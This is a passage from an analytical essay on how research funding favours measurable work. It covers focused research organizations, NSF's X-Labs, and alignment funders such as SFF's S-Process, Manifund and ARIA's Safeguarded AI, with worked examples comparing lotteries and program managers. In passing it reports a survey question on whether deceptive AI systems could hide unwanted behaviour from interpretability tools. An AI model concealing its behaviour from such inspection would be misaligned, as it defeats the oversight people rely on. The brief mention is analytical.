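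The clearest example of that reliability work is from 2026. A bug in Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, could let a false proof through. AI agents have become very good at finding such bugs, and in August de Moura published two reports on bugs in the kernel. In response, Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so that users can check a proof with several different programs (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

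One of them, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel written in Lean that has a proof of its own consistency. Assuming standard set theory is consistent, the proof rules out bugs that would let the kernel accept a contradiction. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the kernel and the proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, who works at the FRO. Breitner then used AI to translate the kernel into another programming language, because a bug in one language's compiler is unlikely to be in the other's too.

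This work is a good case for the FRO model because it protects every proof in Lean but brings in no revenue, and most users would notice it only if it failed. Outside developers also deserve some of the credit, since they wrote the other two new kernels.

The Lean FRO's recent history also supports what Marblestone and Gamick learned about milestones. In September 2026 it switched from yearly plans to six-month ones. Its purpose had stayed the same, but the field was changing too fast for it to know what it should be building a year later.

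### Tech Labs, now X-Labs

Philanthropists paid for most of the first FROs, and the US government is now trying something similar on a larger scale. In December 2025, NSF asked for comments on Tech Labs, a plan to give full-time research teams several years of funding and freedom to run their own work (NSF 2025). It launched the program, renamed X-Labs, in May 2026 with $1.5 billion over ten years.

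The Institute for Progress's *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* had already used the new name in proposing 25 independent research organizations. One type it proposed closely resembles an FRO. NSF staff also told The Scientist that existing models such as FROs had inspired the program.

R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* gives the planned phases:

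| Phase | Length | Money for each team |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (planning) | 9 months | Up to $1.5 million in total |
| 1 | 24–36 months | $10–50 million a year |
| 2 | 24–36 months | $10–50 million a year |

NSF will decide after each of the first two phases which teams continue. A team that completes all three would receive between about $40 million and $300 million, so the whole $1.5 billion could fund only about five to 35 teams through all the phases. An X-Lab at the upper end would be far bigger than any FRO that Marblestone and Gamick describe.

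So far NSF has committed very little of this. On December 7, 2026, it announced that it intends to make Phase 0 awards to seven teams working on scientific instruments. The awards would come to at most $10.5 million, or 0.7% of the total. One would go to Theia Labs, a Convergent Research project to map proteins and sugars inside tissues one molecule at a time. Another would go to a team at MIT, although NSF has promoted the program as a way to support research outside traditional institutions. If Phase 0 lasts nine months as planned, NSF will make its first decisions about full-scale funding around September 2027. In mid-2026 it had not yet written the criteria for those decisions.

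The program has four other topics. One is quantum systems, and NSF added the rest in September 2026: computing near its physical limits, AI for physical systems, and a topic called "From Sequence to Function". A project like Lean doesn't obviously fit any of the four.

X-Labs also have a more commercial purpose than most FROs. NSF says on its program page that teams should go beyond publications and datasets and produce "commercially viable platforms ready for private investment". The ocean atlas is a dataset, and it isn't clear who would invest in it. Rodriques had suggested that a government program would add most by supporting open-source and pre-commercial work, because the private sector already does the rest well. If NSF applies its commercial test strictly, X-Labs could exclude much of the work that FROs are meant to do.

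Pierre Azoulay, who led the study of Howard Hughes investigators, has argued in *Science* that government funding may not be the right way to expand independent labs, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Other critics fear that X-Labs will take money from ordinary grants. The Federation, which has promoted FROs from the start and so is not neutral, replies that the program is only about 2% of NSF's research budget and that the money comes from the directorate that runs it.

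### Uncredited success and unrecognizable success

Marblestone advises would-be founders to be as concrete as possible about what they will build, rather than proposing only a general area or a question to investigate. This is sensible for an organization that has to hire 20 people and assign them work, but it also limits the kinds of neglected research an FRO can take on.

Some work is neglected because its success earns no credit. When someone fixes a proof checker that accepted a false proof, or makes a machine process more samples, everyone in the field can see that the work succeeded, but it may not lead to a professorship or a profit. A focused research organization (FRO) addresses this by paying people a salary to build such tools.

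An FRO does much less for work that is neglected because nobody can yet say what success would look like. The pain researchers in Laboratory B, for example, don't yet know what they should measure. If they founded an FRO and specified the wrong quantity, the team could build an excellent instrument for measuring it, meet every milestone and still learn very little about chronic pain. Convergent's flexible milestones let a team change its approach, but the team still needs a rough idea of its goal.

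Marblestone's best reply is that FROs help open-ended research indirectly, by making it cheaper to test many hypotheses. Suppose each of laboratory B's ideas costs $500,000 to test and has a 5% chance of being right. With $2 million, the lab can test four ideas and has a 19% chance of at least one success. If an FRO's instrument cut the cost of a test to $50,000, the lab could test 40 ideas with the same money, raising that chance to 87%.

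That would be a large benefit, but only if laboratory B could recognize the right answer. If the lab can't tell which of its 40 results explains why pain persists, cheaper tests will mostly give it more results to interpret.

Rodriques notes that some independent labs are more exploratory than FROs, and the Institute for Progress proposed a separate type of X-Lab for open-ended work. Such a lab could give laboratory B time to find out what to measure. But a funder would have no target to use in choosing the lab, and would probably rely on the founders' records, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does. If the funder paid for a $35 million FRO by cutting its open-ended grants, it would move money toward the work that is easiest to specify and leave laboratory B worse off.

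## How alignment research is selected for funding today

A few philanthropists supply most of the money for alignment research outside the AI companies, and people they trust pick the grants. Panels that score proposals and fund the highest-ranked ones, as the NIH's do, control a small part of that money. No alignment funder seems to have chosen grants by lottery. The closest case was in 2021, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) chose the people who recommend its grants partly by random draw.

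Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. It mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking or giving money, estimates what each funder spends. Its figures cover AI safety as a whole, including policy and training programs, and many are best guesses from public information.

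| Funder | Who chooses | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Staff program officers | $400 million | $1 billion |
| SFF | Temporary recommenders, whom the funder weights | $35 million | $30 million |
| Lightcone Commons | Funders and their chosen evaluators | None | $20 million |
| Manifund | Individual "regrantors" and donors | $6 million | $6 million |

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than 70% of the 2025 spending that the *Bulletin* lists. Its share may fall, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, could direct $350 million in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, could give $250 million.

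### Program officers with a list of topics

Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page for trainees who want to join the team, staff write up possible projects, assessing their importance, neglectedness and tractability, and interview outside experts. They then pitch the neglected projects to researchers who might take them on. They also process unsolicited proposals and write public calls for new ones.

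Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* is the best-known of these calls. In 2025, the staff and their technical advisers listed research areas and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months, or much more if the applications were good enough. Grants could range from credits for running AI models to enough money to start a new organization. Open Philanthropy encouraged people to apply even if they had "barely thought about" the topics.

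A program officer can decide that a slow theoretical question matters and look for someone to work on it. But a researcher with an idea that nobody on the staff has thought of has to compete for their attention. EA Funds, which runs several charitable funds, makes this argument for open applications and expects many of its best grants to go to projects it "wouldn't have known to solicit".

A single grant from Coefficient Giving can also outweigh everything the smaller funders do. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far was $160 million to the organization Resolution. That is nearly five times what SFF recommended in its 2025 round.

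### SFF's algorithm

SFF organizes grants mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its method, the S-Process, lets several people with different views each fund what they think is best, so nobody has to win over a majority. A round goes like this:

1. Applicants fill in a form that also requests a Speculation Grant, which is quick money that a trusted "speculator" can approve before the round. Applicants who receive one are guaranteed consideration. A recommender can add others, but SFF says this is rare.
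2. Recommenders skim the applications, investigate some of them and discuss them. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. The curve falls as the applicant gets more money.
3. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
4. An algorithm combines the curves. In effect, the recommenders take turns giving a small sum to whichever applicant they value most at that point, counting what the others have already given.
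5. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

Suppose Tallinn has $300,000 and gives three recommenders equal shares. The recommenders are considering a theory group, a laboratory that tests AI models and a training course. Each cell in the table shows how much a recommender values an applicant's first, second and third $50,000.

| Applicant | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory group | 6, 5, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 2.0, 1.7, 0.7 |
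| Testing laboratory | 4, 3, 2 | 9, 7, 5 | 8, 6, 4 | 7.0, 5.3, 3.7 |
| Training course | 3, 2, 1 | 6, 4, 3 | 7, 5, 3 | 5.3, 3.7, 2.3 |

Ana goes first and gives $50,000 to the theory group. Ben then gives $50,000 to the testing laboratory. Chloe values the laboratory's first $50,000 at 8 and its second at only 6. Ben has already given the first, so she gives $50,000 to the course, which she values at 7. In the second round, each of them gives another $50,000 to the same applicant, so all three applicants end up with $100,000.

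A funder that used the average column would spend the same $300,000 differently. The six highest values in that column all belong to the laboratory and the course, so those two would receive $150,000 each and the theory group would get nothing. Ben and Chloe think the theory group is worthless, but under SFF's method they cannot block its funding.

Ana can't get more for the theory group by multiplying all her numbers by ten, because the algorithm only compares her values with one another. Her influence depends on the budget Tallinn gives her. If he moved half of it to Ben, the theory group would receive $50,000 and the laboratory $150,000. She could still try to save money by hiding her interest in an applicant that Ben is likely to fund anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and four-time recommender, says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the method somewhat, but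 not without making it obvious.

### What one enthusiastic track can fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that twelve recommenders took part, six in a Main Track and three each in tracks on freedom and fairness. They recommended $34.33 million, more than the $10–20 million that SFF had expected.

Of the 88 recommendations in the announcement, 30 got all their money from one track, for a combined total of about $4.5 million, or 13% of all the money recommended. AI Safety Camp, which brings people together to work on research projects, received all of its $200,000 from the Freedom Track. That track's three recommenders also supplied $1.56 million of the $1.61 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations in the field.

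These figures don't prove that the other recommenders would have rejected the projects. A track may have given nothing because its recommenders thought someone else had already supplied enough. SFF also publishes amounts only by track, so readers can't tell whether a grant had one supporter or three.

The round also included something close to panel review. SFF created a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated person whose curves were the average of everyone else's, and used those curves to direct $3.58 million. None of that money went to AI Safety Camp or MIRI.

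Tallinn's choice of whom to trust made an even bigger difference. SFF expected the Freedom Track to direct $2–4 million, but it directed $13.99 million, almost as much as the Main Track, which had twice as many people. An enthusiastic recommender on the Fairness Track had much less power, since that track directed only $1.8 million. SFF notes that recommenders often funded applications outside their own track.

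### Thirty hours and 200 applications

In 2026, SFF planned to distribute $20–40 million across a main round and three new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The main round received about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before, and the process was under strain.

In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), one of that round's recommenders complains that SFF told them to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. The recommender probably read no application in full, and colleagues often relied on AI summaries. SFF's staff replied that recommenders had to skim all the proposals but form opinions on only 50. Even without the skimming and the meetings, 30 hours would allow 36 minutes for each of those 50. Mowshowitz, who has a more favorable view of SFF overall, also writes that the process "was clearly breaking down" under the number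 of applications.

Lack of time is a particular problem for research that is hard to evaluate. In half an hour, a recommender can understand a plan to test the newest AI models, but probably not an unfamiliar mathematical theory. Anyone who champions the theory probably knew of it, or of the people behind it, before the round began.

The curves can also misrepresent what a recommender thinks. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the recommender changed some of them after the critic objected. A participant who thought the complaint might be about his curves said they made more sense in context. The critic still considers the grants moderately good and guesses they achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

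The same critic's deeper objection, in *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, is that recommenders compete to impress the person whose money they direct, so they have reason to say what that person wants to hear. If so, a project's champion in the S-Process still has to persuade Tallinn, though not a panel, and a project with visible results is easier to defend to either. Oliver Habryka, who has helped build the software, replies that recommenders with different worldviews criticize one another in front of the funder, whereas a foundation's staff share a reputation and tend to protect it.

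Commenters on the same essay point out that a foundation can also decide that a project should exist and spend months finding people to do it. A recommender who serves for three months can't promise funding for such a project. SFF has some continuity, since three to six recommenders usually return from earlier rounds and 30 to 40 speculators stay on, but most of them respond to applications instead of starting projects.

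### Lightcone Commons and the end of the Long-Term Future Fund

Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) announces a platform that opens the S-Process to many funders at once. He expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, with recommendations due around October 23, 2026. He planned further rounds every three months. Tallinn tentatively offered $10 million if other funders matched it, and Moskovitz about $5 million.

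Each funder ranks projects directly, ranks evaluators to follow, or does both. When several want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder has $3 million, another has $1 million, and both want a project to get at least $100,000. The first pays $75,000 and the second pays $25,000. If only the second wants the project to get $150,000, it pays the last $50,000 alone. No funder or evaluator can veto a grant that someone else wants to make.

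Two changes from SFF could help research that takes time to understand. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise, so a specialist in theory could spend the whole round on theory. Applicants also no longer need a Speculation Grant to be sure of consideration, so they don't first have to persuade someone who is deciding quickly. The platform keeps a version of those early grants by letting funders give individuals a budget for immediate grants. If the next round supports a project that already received an immediate grant, the first money allocated to the project goes back into the budget of the person who made the grant.

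Other features could have the opposite effect. Staff rate each application from one to five stars before the evaluators see it, which may steer attention toward proposals that make a good first impression. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, so they are paid more if funders find their recommendations convincing.

The new platform is also taking most of the remaining money from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which is closing. The LTFF has been a main source of small grants for individuals and new projects. According to EA Funds, its parent, it has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000. The people who chose its grants spent most of their time doing research or running organizations.

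Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, explains the decision in *Closing the LTFF*. There are now many other funders, and the managers have other work they consider more valuable. Some of the grants that excited him most, such as those to individuals or for-profit companies, also caused the most legal trouble or risk to the parent organization's reputation. Over time, he found himself adjusting what he would consider to suit the organization. This bias differs from measurability bias, but it can hurt the same unconventional applicants.

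Parikh also explains why the new team won't keep the name. He thinks the LTFF's record is "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement", so a different team shouldn't inherit it. If he is right, donors can't learn much about a fund from its past grants once the people have changed.

Up to three-quarters of the balance will go mainly through Lightcone Commons, where the LTFF's managers will decide how to spend it. The rest will help start the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team and about $1 million. Its grants will typically be below $150,000.

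EA Funds is unusually open about expecting most of the new fund's grants to achieve little or nothing and a few "home runs" to make up for the rest. It also wants donors to judge the fund by its quarterly reports. Those can show whether the fund answers applicants quickly, but a quarter is far too short to tell a slow success from a failure, and even a year or two may not be enough.

### Manifund's regrantors

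Manifund gives individuals a budget and lets them make grants on their own judgment, which it calls regranting. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. For 2026, Manifund proposed starting 10 to 15 regrantors with $100,000 each and giving more to those who make exciting grants. The budget limits how much a regrantor's mistakes can cost, and an applicant whom one regrantor turns down can try another.

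Manifund looks for regrantors with taste, spare time and access to good projects, and many of the best have been employees of AI companies. It argues that a part-time regrantor's first $100,000 will often do more good than a professional's last $100,000, because everyone knows about a few opportunities that others have missed. This is a good argument for having many regrantors with small budgets, but relying on what regrantors know puts researchers unknown to them at a disadvantage.

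Manifund has published one of the few reviews of past alignment grants. Its main example is Timaeus, a research group that received its initial funding of $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received the $160 million grant. Manifund treats its early grant like an investor's stake and calculates that it grew 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on all its regranting.

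Manifund picked its examples from its successes, but that isn't a fatal flaw, because if a single grant really did justify the whole program's spending, it wouldn't matter how many others failed. The weak point is using later funding to measure success. The $160 million shows that Coefficient Giving thought highly of the merged organization, but not that its research has made AI systems safer. This measure also favors work that the next funder finds easy to judge.

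Other projects in the review had more direct results. A $190,000 grant paid for 3,600 questions that test whether AI models have dangerous knowledge, and the set became a standard benchmark. Neuronpedia received its first $2,500 from Manifund for a game, then became a tool that AI companies now use to study the inner workings of models. The success of useful products like these is much easier to recognize than that of a theory. The review doesn't compare any of these projects with ones that the regrantors turned down, and there seems to be no such comparison for any other alignment funder.

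### Britain's two public programs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from the government and outside partners. The fund uses a more conventional method, inviting proposals in a list of research areas. These include complexity theory and game theory, so theorists don't have to present their work as experiments on today's models.

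The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) relies on program directors, as DARPA does. Its Safeguarded AI program began with an ambitious technical thesis from its first director, David Dalrymple. People would write a mathematical model of some system, such as a power grid, and a precise statement of what counts as safe. An AI would propose a plan for running the system and prove that the plan meets the safety conditions in that model. Separate software would check the proof. If the model was accurate, people could rely on the plan without having to trust the AI.

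According to Ammann's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, the program's original aim in 2024 was to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields. This gave the director a target even though nobody knew how to reach it. Technical Area 1 would build the mathematical tools, and Technical Area 2 would develop the machine learning to use them.

ARIA planned to spend £18 million on Technical Area 2. It first funded up to five teams to write full proposals over three and a half months, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA then offered the entire £18 million to a single organization in its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025), which was also open to teams without earlier funding. The plan resembled a focused research organization, with one nonprofit team building a defined set of capabilities. Applications closed on October 1, 2025.

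Eight weeks later, ARIA dropped the plan. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose AI had advanced faster than expected. Ordinary models might soon be able to use the tools, so ARIA had less reason to pay for specialized systems that could. It decided to make the tools themselves broader and more powerful.

This was a good use of a program director's power to stop work. The £18 million could have bought something that the AI companies were about to produce anyway, and a conventional five-year grant would have been harder to redirect. But applicants had spent months on proposals for a grant that ARIA never made. The cancellation is weak evidence for or against the original thesis, because nobody had yet tried to carry out Technical Area 2's main research.

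Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director and revised the thesis. ARIA says the program is now shifting toward applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics, and will turn the tools into open infrastructure. Engineers in both fields already use mathematical proofs to check designs, so it should be easier to see whether the tools work. The shift may be the best way to make the tools useful quickly, but it could leave less room for the original thesis's harder problem of writing an accurate model and a good definition of safety for a messier part of the world.

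### How much goes to theory

No funder publishes the share of its alignment money that goes to work with quick empirical feedback, and there are no good figures for the share of researchers who do such work. The closest published breakdown, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, finds that 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 money went to AI and 7% to biological risks. Its AI category combines slow mathematical research with policy work and tests of current models.

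SFF has a reputation for supporting unusual projects, but theory probably received only 5% to 16% of the round, based on a rough estimate from its list of grants. Seven grants, worth $1.67 million or about 5% of the round, went to people and groups that mainly work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for any system to have beliefs and goals. This figure leaves out theory at organizations that also do other things. Adding the full grants of six of these organizations, including MIRI and Timaeus, would raise the share to 16%, which is certainly too high because MIRI now does a lot of policy work.

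A low share doesn't prove measurability bias, since few people do this kind of research and small groups can't spend much. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) used the recommenders' curves to simulate a larger budget. With another $15 million, the biggest increase would have been $1.21 million for METR, which tests what AI models can do. None of the five largest increases would have gone to a group that mainly does theory. The recommenders may have seen less value in theory, or may only have thought that the theorists already had nearly as much money as they could use.

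The seven theory grants also didn't depend on a single advocate. Both the Main Track and the Freedom Track supported six of them, and the Synthetic Mean Recommender funded all seven. It put almost 10% of its budget into them, about twice their share of the whole round. Averaging didn't exclude theory here, though an average can still reflect a few very strong supporters. The recommenders included people who already knew the field well, such as MIRI's president, Nate Soares, so SFF's choice of recommenders may have helped theory more than its algorithm did.

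## Whether each remedy would work for alignment research

Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from medicine, energy and the humanities, and alignment research differs from those fields in ways that affect which remedies suit it. It has few qualified reviewers, and they disagree about which approaches matter. There is no agreed way to measure success afterwards, some of the work could speed up dangerous capabilities, and there may be little time. As in other fields, funders are partly justified in preferring measurable work, because early results are evidence and let them correct mistakes sooner. The remedies are meant only for the part of that preference that isn't justified.

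### Too few people to read the proposals

Julian Hazell roughly estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide work full time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. Hazell had just left Coefficient Giving, where he regularly saw plausible proposals rejected or delayed because nobody had time to evaluate them. According to Coefficient Giving's recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

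Some readers of the post doubted that good grantmaking needs so much staff time. One, who has sometimes recommended grants for SFF, pointed out that SFF's temporary recommenders direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work, relying mostly on common sense. This reader argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if that works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't. The post's author replied that a good organization may lack money for other reasons, such as wanting a wider range of donors, and that the new staff would spend most of their time finding founders for projects nobody has proposed. That is a reasonable answer about new projects, but it doesn't explain why plausible proposals already in the queue should wait.

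A funder could also recruit reviewers from the wider AI field, but many would need some preparation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of 111 AI experts, of whom 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Reviewers could read up on that idea in an afternoon, but learning to judge whether a new theory of agents is promising takes much longer.

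People with the background to judge alignment proposals tend to know one another. The LTFF's grantmakers, for example, mostly worked in the field they were funding. Hiding applicants' names would probably help less in alignment research than in Austria's 1000 Ideas program, because a specialist in a very small field can often tell whose idea a proposal is.

### Disagreement that more reviewers won't settle

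*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) asked researchers to rate areas of AI safety and security on a five-point scale. Of the 515 people invited, 53 rated at least one of the 105 areas. Respondents agreed about practical work such as monitoring AI agents, for which the variance of the ratings was about 0.5 for both importance and tractability.

The raters agreed much less about "building verifiable and robust AI architectures", an area close to the original thesis of ARIA's Safeguarded AI program. The variance was 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability. The average importance rating of 3.92 could combine many high ratings with a few very low ones. For example, 12 ratings made up of seven 5s, two 4s, a 2 and two 1s would give that average and variance. Feature and circuit analysis, which tries to work out what the parts of a model compute, was about as divisive, but only seven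 people rated its importance, so one or two of them could have accounted for much of the disagreement.

CaML, a group that studies how to build compassion into AI systems, found a similar split in 2026. It asked 14 researchers, and readers of an online forum, whether deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behavior from tools that inspect a model's internals. Of the forum readers who voted, 84% agreed, while the researchers were divided almost evenly. The researchers weren't typical of the field, since about half seem to study mainly animals, digital minds or extreme suffering. One of them, Michael Dickens, wrote in the discussion under *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* that he doesn't expect any current approach to alignment to work.

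The survey of 111 experts found that they fell into two groups, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Much of the disagreement among NIH reviewers looked like noise, which more reviewers would help reduce. But if alignment reviewers start from different premises, their average score will mostly reflect how many people the funder invited from each group.

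### No agreed measure, possible harm and little time

O'Brien and colleagues ranked research areas by multiplying importance by tractability. They counted an area as tractable if about $10 million over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements". Including tractability substantially lowered the rank of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Out of 76 areas, it tied for 19th in importance but came 39th in the combined ranking.

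Part of that drop is reasonable, because a funder with $10 million should care how much the money will achieve. But the definition also requires the progress to be measurable within two years. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definition puts slow research at a disadvantage, and they separately list important areas with low tractability.

The lack of a measure also makes it harder for the field to assess its own work. Arb Research tried to include early-stage work in its 2025 review of alignment projects, but admits that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems". When CaML asked whether research on preventing suffering on a vast scale was on track, respondents complained that the area has no clear feedback loops. Without that feedback, a funder can't easily learn which of its reviewers choose well, and may keep relying on those who don't.

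A failed project can also do harm beyond wasting the grant. One respondent to O'Brien and colleagues' survey worried that research on predicting new AI capabilities, the survey's top-ranked area, would help people build dangerous ones. But in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, alignment researchers generally disagreed that research should be avoided if it might advance capabilities. They are probably right, since almost anything that helps people understand AI systems could also help improve them.

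Still, the possibility of harm weakens the usual argument for taking risks. Laboratory B's pain project was worth 2 units because it had a 5% chance of a result worth 40, and failure would waste only the money. If an alignment project had the same chance of success and also a 3% chance of doing 40 units of harm, it would be worth only 0.8, the same as laboratory A's safe study.

Funders also have to consider whether a result will arrive in time to affect the AI systems that matter most. According to Coefficient Giving's post, many employees of leading AI companies increasingly expect full automation of AI research within a year or two. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports from METR's tests of public models that the abilities needed for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. A result that arrives in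 2031 may therefore be too late. If a funder thinks there is a 50% chance of that and halves the project's value, the discount is sensible and doesn't show bias. AI may also shorten the research itself, in which case the discount should be smaller.

### Lotteries for small grants

A lottery would be most useful for small grants that funders now reject or delay because they have no time to compare them. Reviewers would check each proposal for competence and danger, and a draw would choose among those that passed. Reviewers who disagree about premises would only need to agree that a proposal is competent, which is much easier than agreeing that its approach is right. They also couldn't favor a friend in the final choice.

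Screening proposals before a lottery still requires the scarce experts, and their disagreements can affect which proposals pass. A reviewer who thinks an approach is hopeless may call every proposal that uses it incompetent. The funder could tell reviewers to judge each proposal by the standards of its own approach, but then the draw would fund each approach in proportion to the number of proposals that pass. That number depends on how many people work on the approach and how easy it is to write proposals about it, neither of which is a good guide to its value. The funder could avoid this by running a separate draw for each approach, but someone would then have to decide how much money each draw gets.

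Lotteries are also a poor fit for the biggest grants. A funder considering $160 million for a single organization has good reason to investigate it thoroughly, and has no pool of similarly strong applicants to draw from.

### Overrides, with a check for danger

Golden tickets are more likely to work in alignment research than Wang's results on rejected conference papers suggest. Lone supporters in the conference data may just have been generous. In alignment, a reviewer may be the only supporter because they accept a premise that the others reject, and if that premise is true, their support is justified. SFF's recommenders already have a similar power, so tickets would add most to a conventional program such as the UK's Alignment Project.

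A serious objection to tickets is that they make it easier to fund dangerous projects as well as neglected ones. Suppose ten reviewers each have a ticket and a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. If they err independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one will want to fund it. A good idea that only one expert in ten would champion has the same chance of finding support, so tickets can't help neglected ideas without also helping dangerous ones unless the funder assesses danger separately from value.

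The funder could screen out dangerous work by letting any reviewer refer a proposal, with written reasons, to specialists in dangerous capabilities. The specialists would decide only whether the work is too dangerous. Giving every reviewer a veto would be simpler, but reviewers could use it to block research they merely dislike. The funder should also require champions to disclose their ties to the applicant, since in such a small field a champion could easily give a ticket to a colleague.

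### Long awards when few people have records

Alignment researchers may need to change direction quickly, because an individual's project can become obsolete as fast as ARIA's £18 million plan did. With a flexible award, a researcher can abandon the old plan without asking anyone. Long awards also save reviewers' time. The LTFF's average grant of about $42,000 would rarely support someone for more than a year, so reviewers would have to make several separate decisions to fund one person for five years.

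But few people in the field have the long records that this approach depends on, and reviewers disagree about which of those records are good. One camp may consider a researcher outstanding while another thinks the same person has spent ten years on the wrong problem.

The Howard Hughes appointments also took four or five years to show an effect. If the forecasts of rapid automation are right, an alignment funder would pay the full cost of similar appointments and see little of the benefit.

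A shorter version might keep some of the advantages. The funder could pay for two years, then extend the grant for two more if the researcher had good reasons for pursuing some ideas and dropping others. This would resemble the lenient first review at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Judging those reasons would take more expert time than counting papers, and there is no evidence yet on whether this approach would work in alignment.

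### Managers, blind spots and a lottery as the benchmark

Staff with wide discretion already control most alignment money. They can recruit people for work that nobody has proposed, consider dangers that would be unwise to discuss in public, and move money within weeks when the technology changes. The main worry is that one person's mistaken belief can keep a line of research from being funded for years, and without a measure of success, the mistake may go unnoticed.

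To see how much better than chance a manager has to be, suppose 60 proposals pass a screen, four of them would turn out to be valuable, and there are 20 awards. A lottery gives each proposal a one-in-three chance, so it funds about 1.3 of the valuable ones on average. It funds none of them in about one draw in five.

Suppose instead that a manager gives valuable proposals double weight, so that each is twice as likely to win as a proposal that isn't valuable. The weights add up to 56 + (4 × 2) = 64. Each valuable proposal then has a 20 × 2 ÷ 64 = 63% chance of winning, and the manager funds 2.5 of them on average.

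Now give the manager a blind spot that makes two of the four look worthless. Those two have no chance, and the weights of the others add up to 56 + (2 × 2) = 60. The two that the manager recognizes have a 67% chance each, so the average falls to 1.3, the same as the lottery's. More generally, the manager beats the lottery only if

weight given to valuable work × share of valuable work recognized > 1

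A manager who gives valuable work triple weight but recognizes only a third of it also just breaks even. The result also depends heavily on whether the manager rejects the unfamiliar proposals or is merely unsure about them. If the manager treats the two unfamiliar proposals as ordinary ones, the average is 1.9.

| Who chooses the 20 awards | Valuable proposals funded, on average |
|---|---|
| Lottery | 1.3 |
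| One manager who recognizes all four | 2.5 |
| One manager who treats two of the four as ordinary | 1.9 |
| One manager who rejects two of the four | 1.3 |
| Two managers who each reject a different two, taking turns with the same 60 proposals | 1.5 |
| The same two managers, with each valuable proposal going to the one who recognizes it | 2.5 |

The last two rows assume that each manager has 10 awards, and in the final row each manager also sees only half of the proposals. Hiring managers with different views gives every valuable proposal some chance of funding, but it raises the average only slightly if they all choose from the same pile. The average rises much more when each proposal reaches someone who can recognize its value.

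Applicants often know which manager would suit their proposal, so a funder could let them choose one and try another if the first says no, as Manifund's applicants can. A second manager who overlooks the same things as the first wouldn't help, so a funder should care more about how much its managers' views differ than about how many managers it has.

The double weight is only an assumption. Even at ARPA-E, where researchers could compare the directors' choices with reviewers' scores, nobody could tell whether the projects the directors picked were better than the ones they turned down.

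### Research teams for tools that every camp can use

A focused research organization (FRO) can avoid much of the disagreement by building something useful to several camps. A proof checker or a secure environment for testing AI agents doesn't depend on one theory of how AI could go wrong. O'Brien and colleagues' survey suggests that an FRO might also help with security engineering. Respondents rated several kinds of it, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, as very important but hard to advance with $10 million in two years. A typical FRO has two to five times as much money and more time, and a full-time team can plan this kind of work.

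An FRO would be a poor fit for research on eliciting latent knowledge. Researchers haven't settled what a finished solution would look like, so its founders could easily commit 20 people to the wrong design.

Even a well-specified tool may not stay useful throughout the project, because AI companies could soon produce something better. A good test of what AI systems can do also gives companies a target to train against, so the tool could speed up the capabilities it was meant to monitor. An FRO would therefore need to plan who gets access to the tool and who maintains it after the project ends.

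### What AI changes for funders

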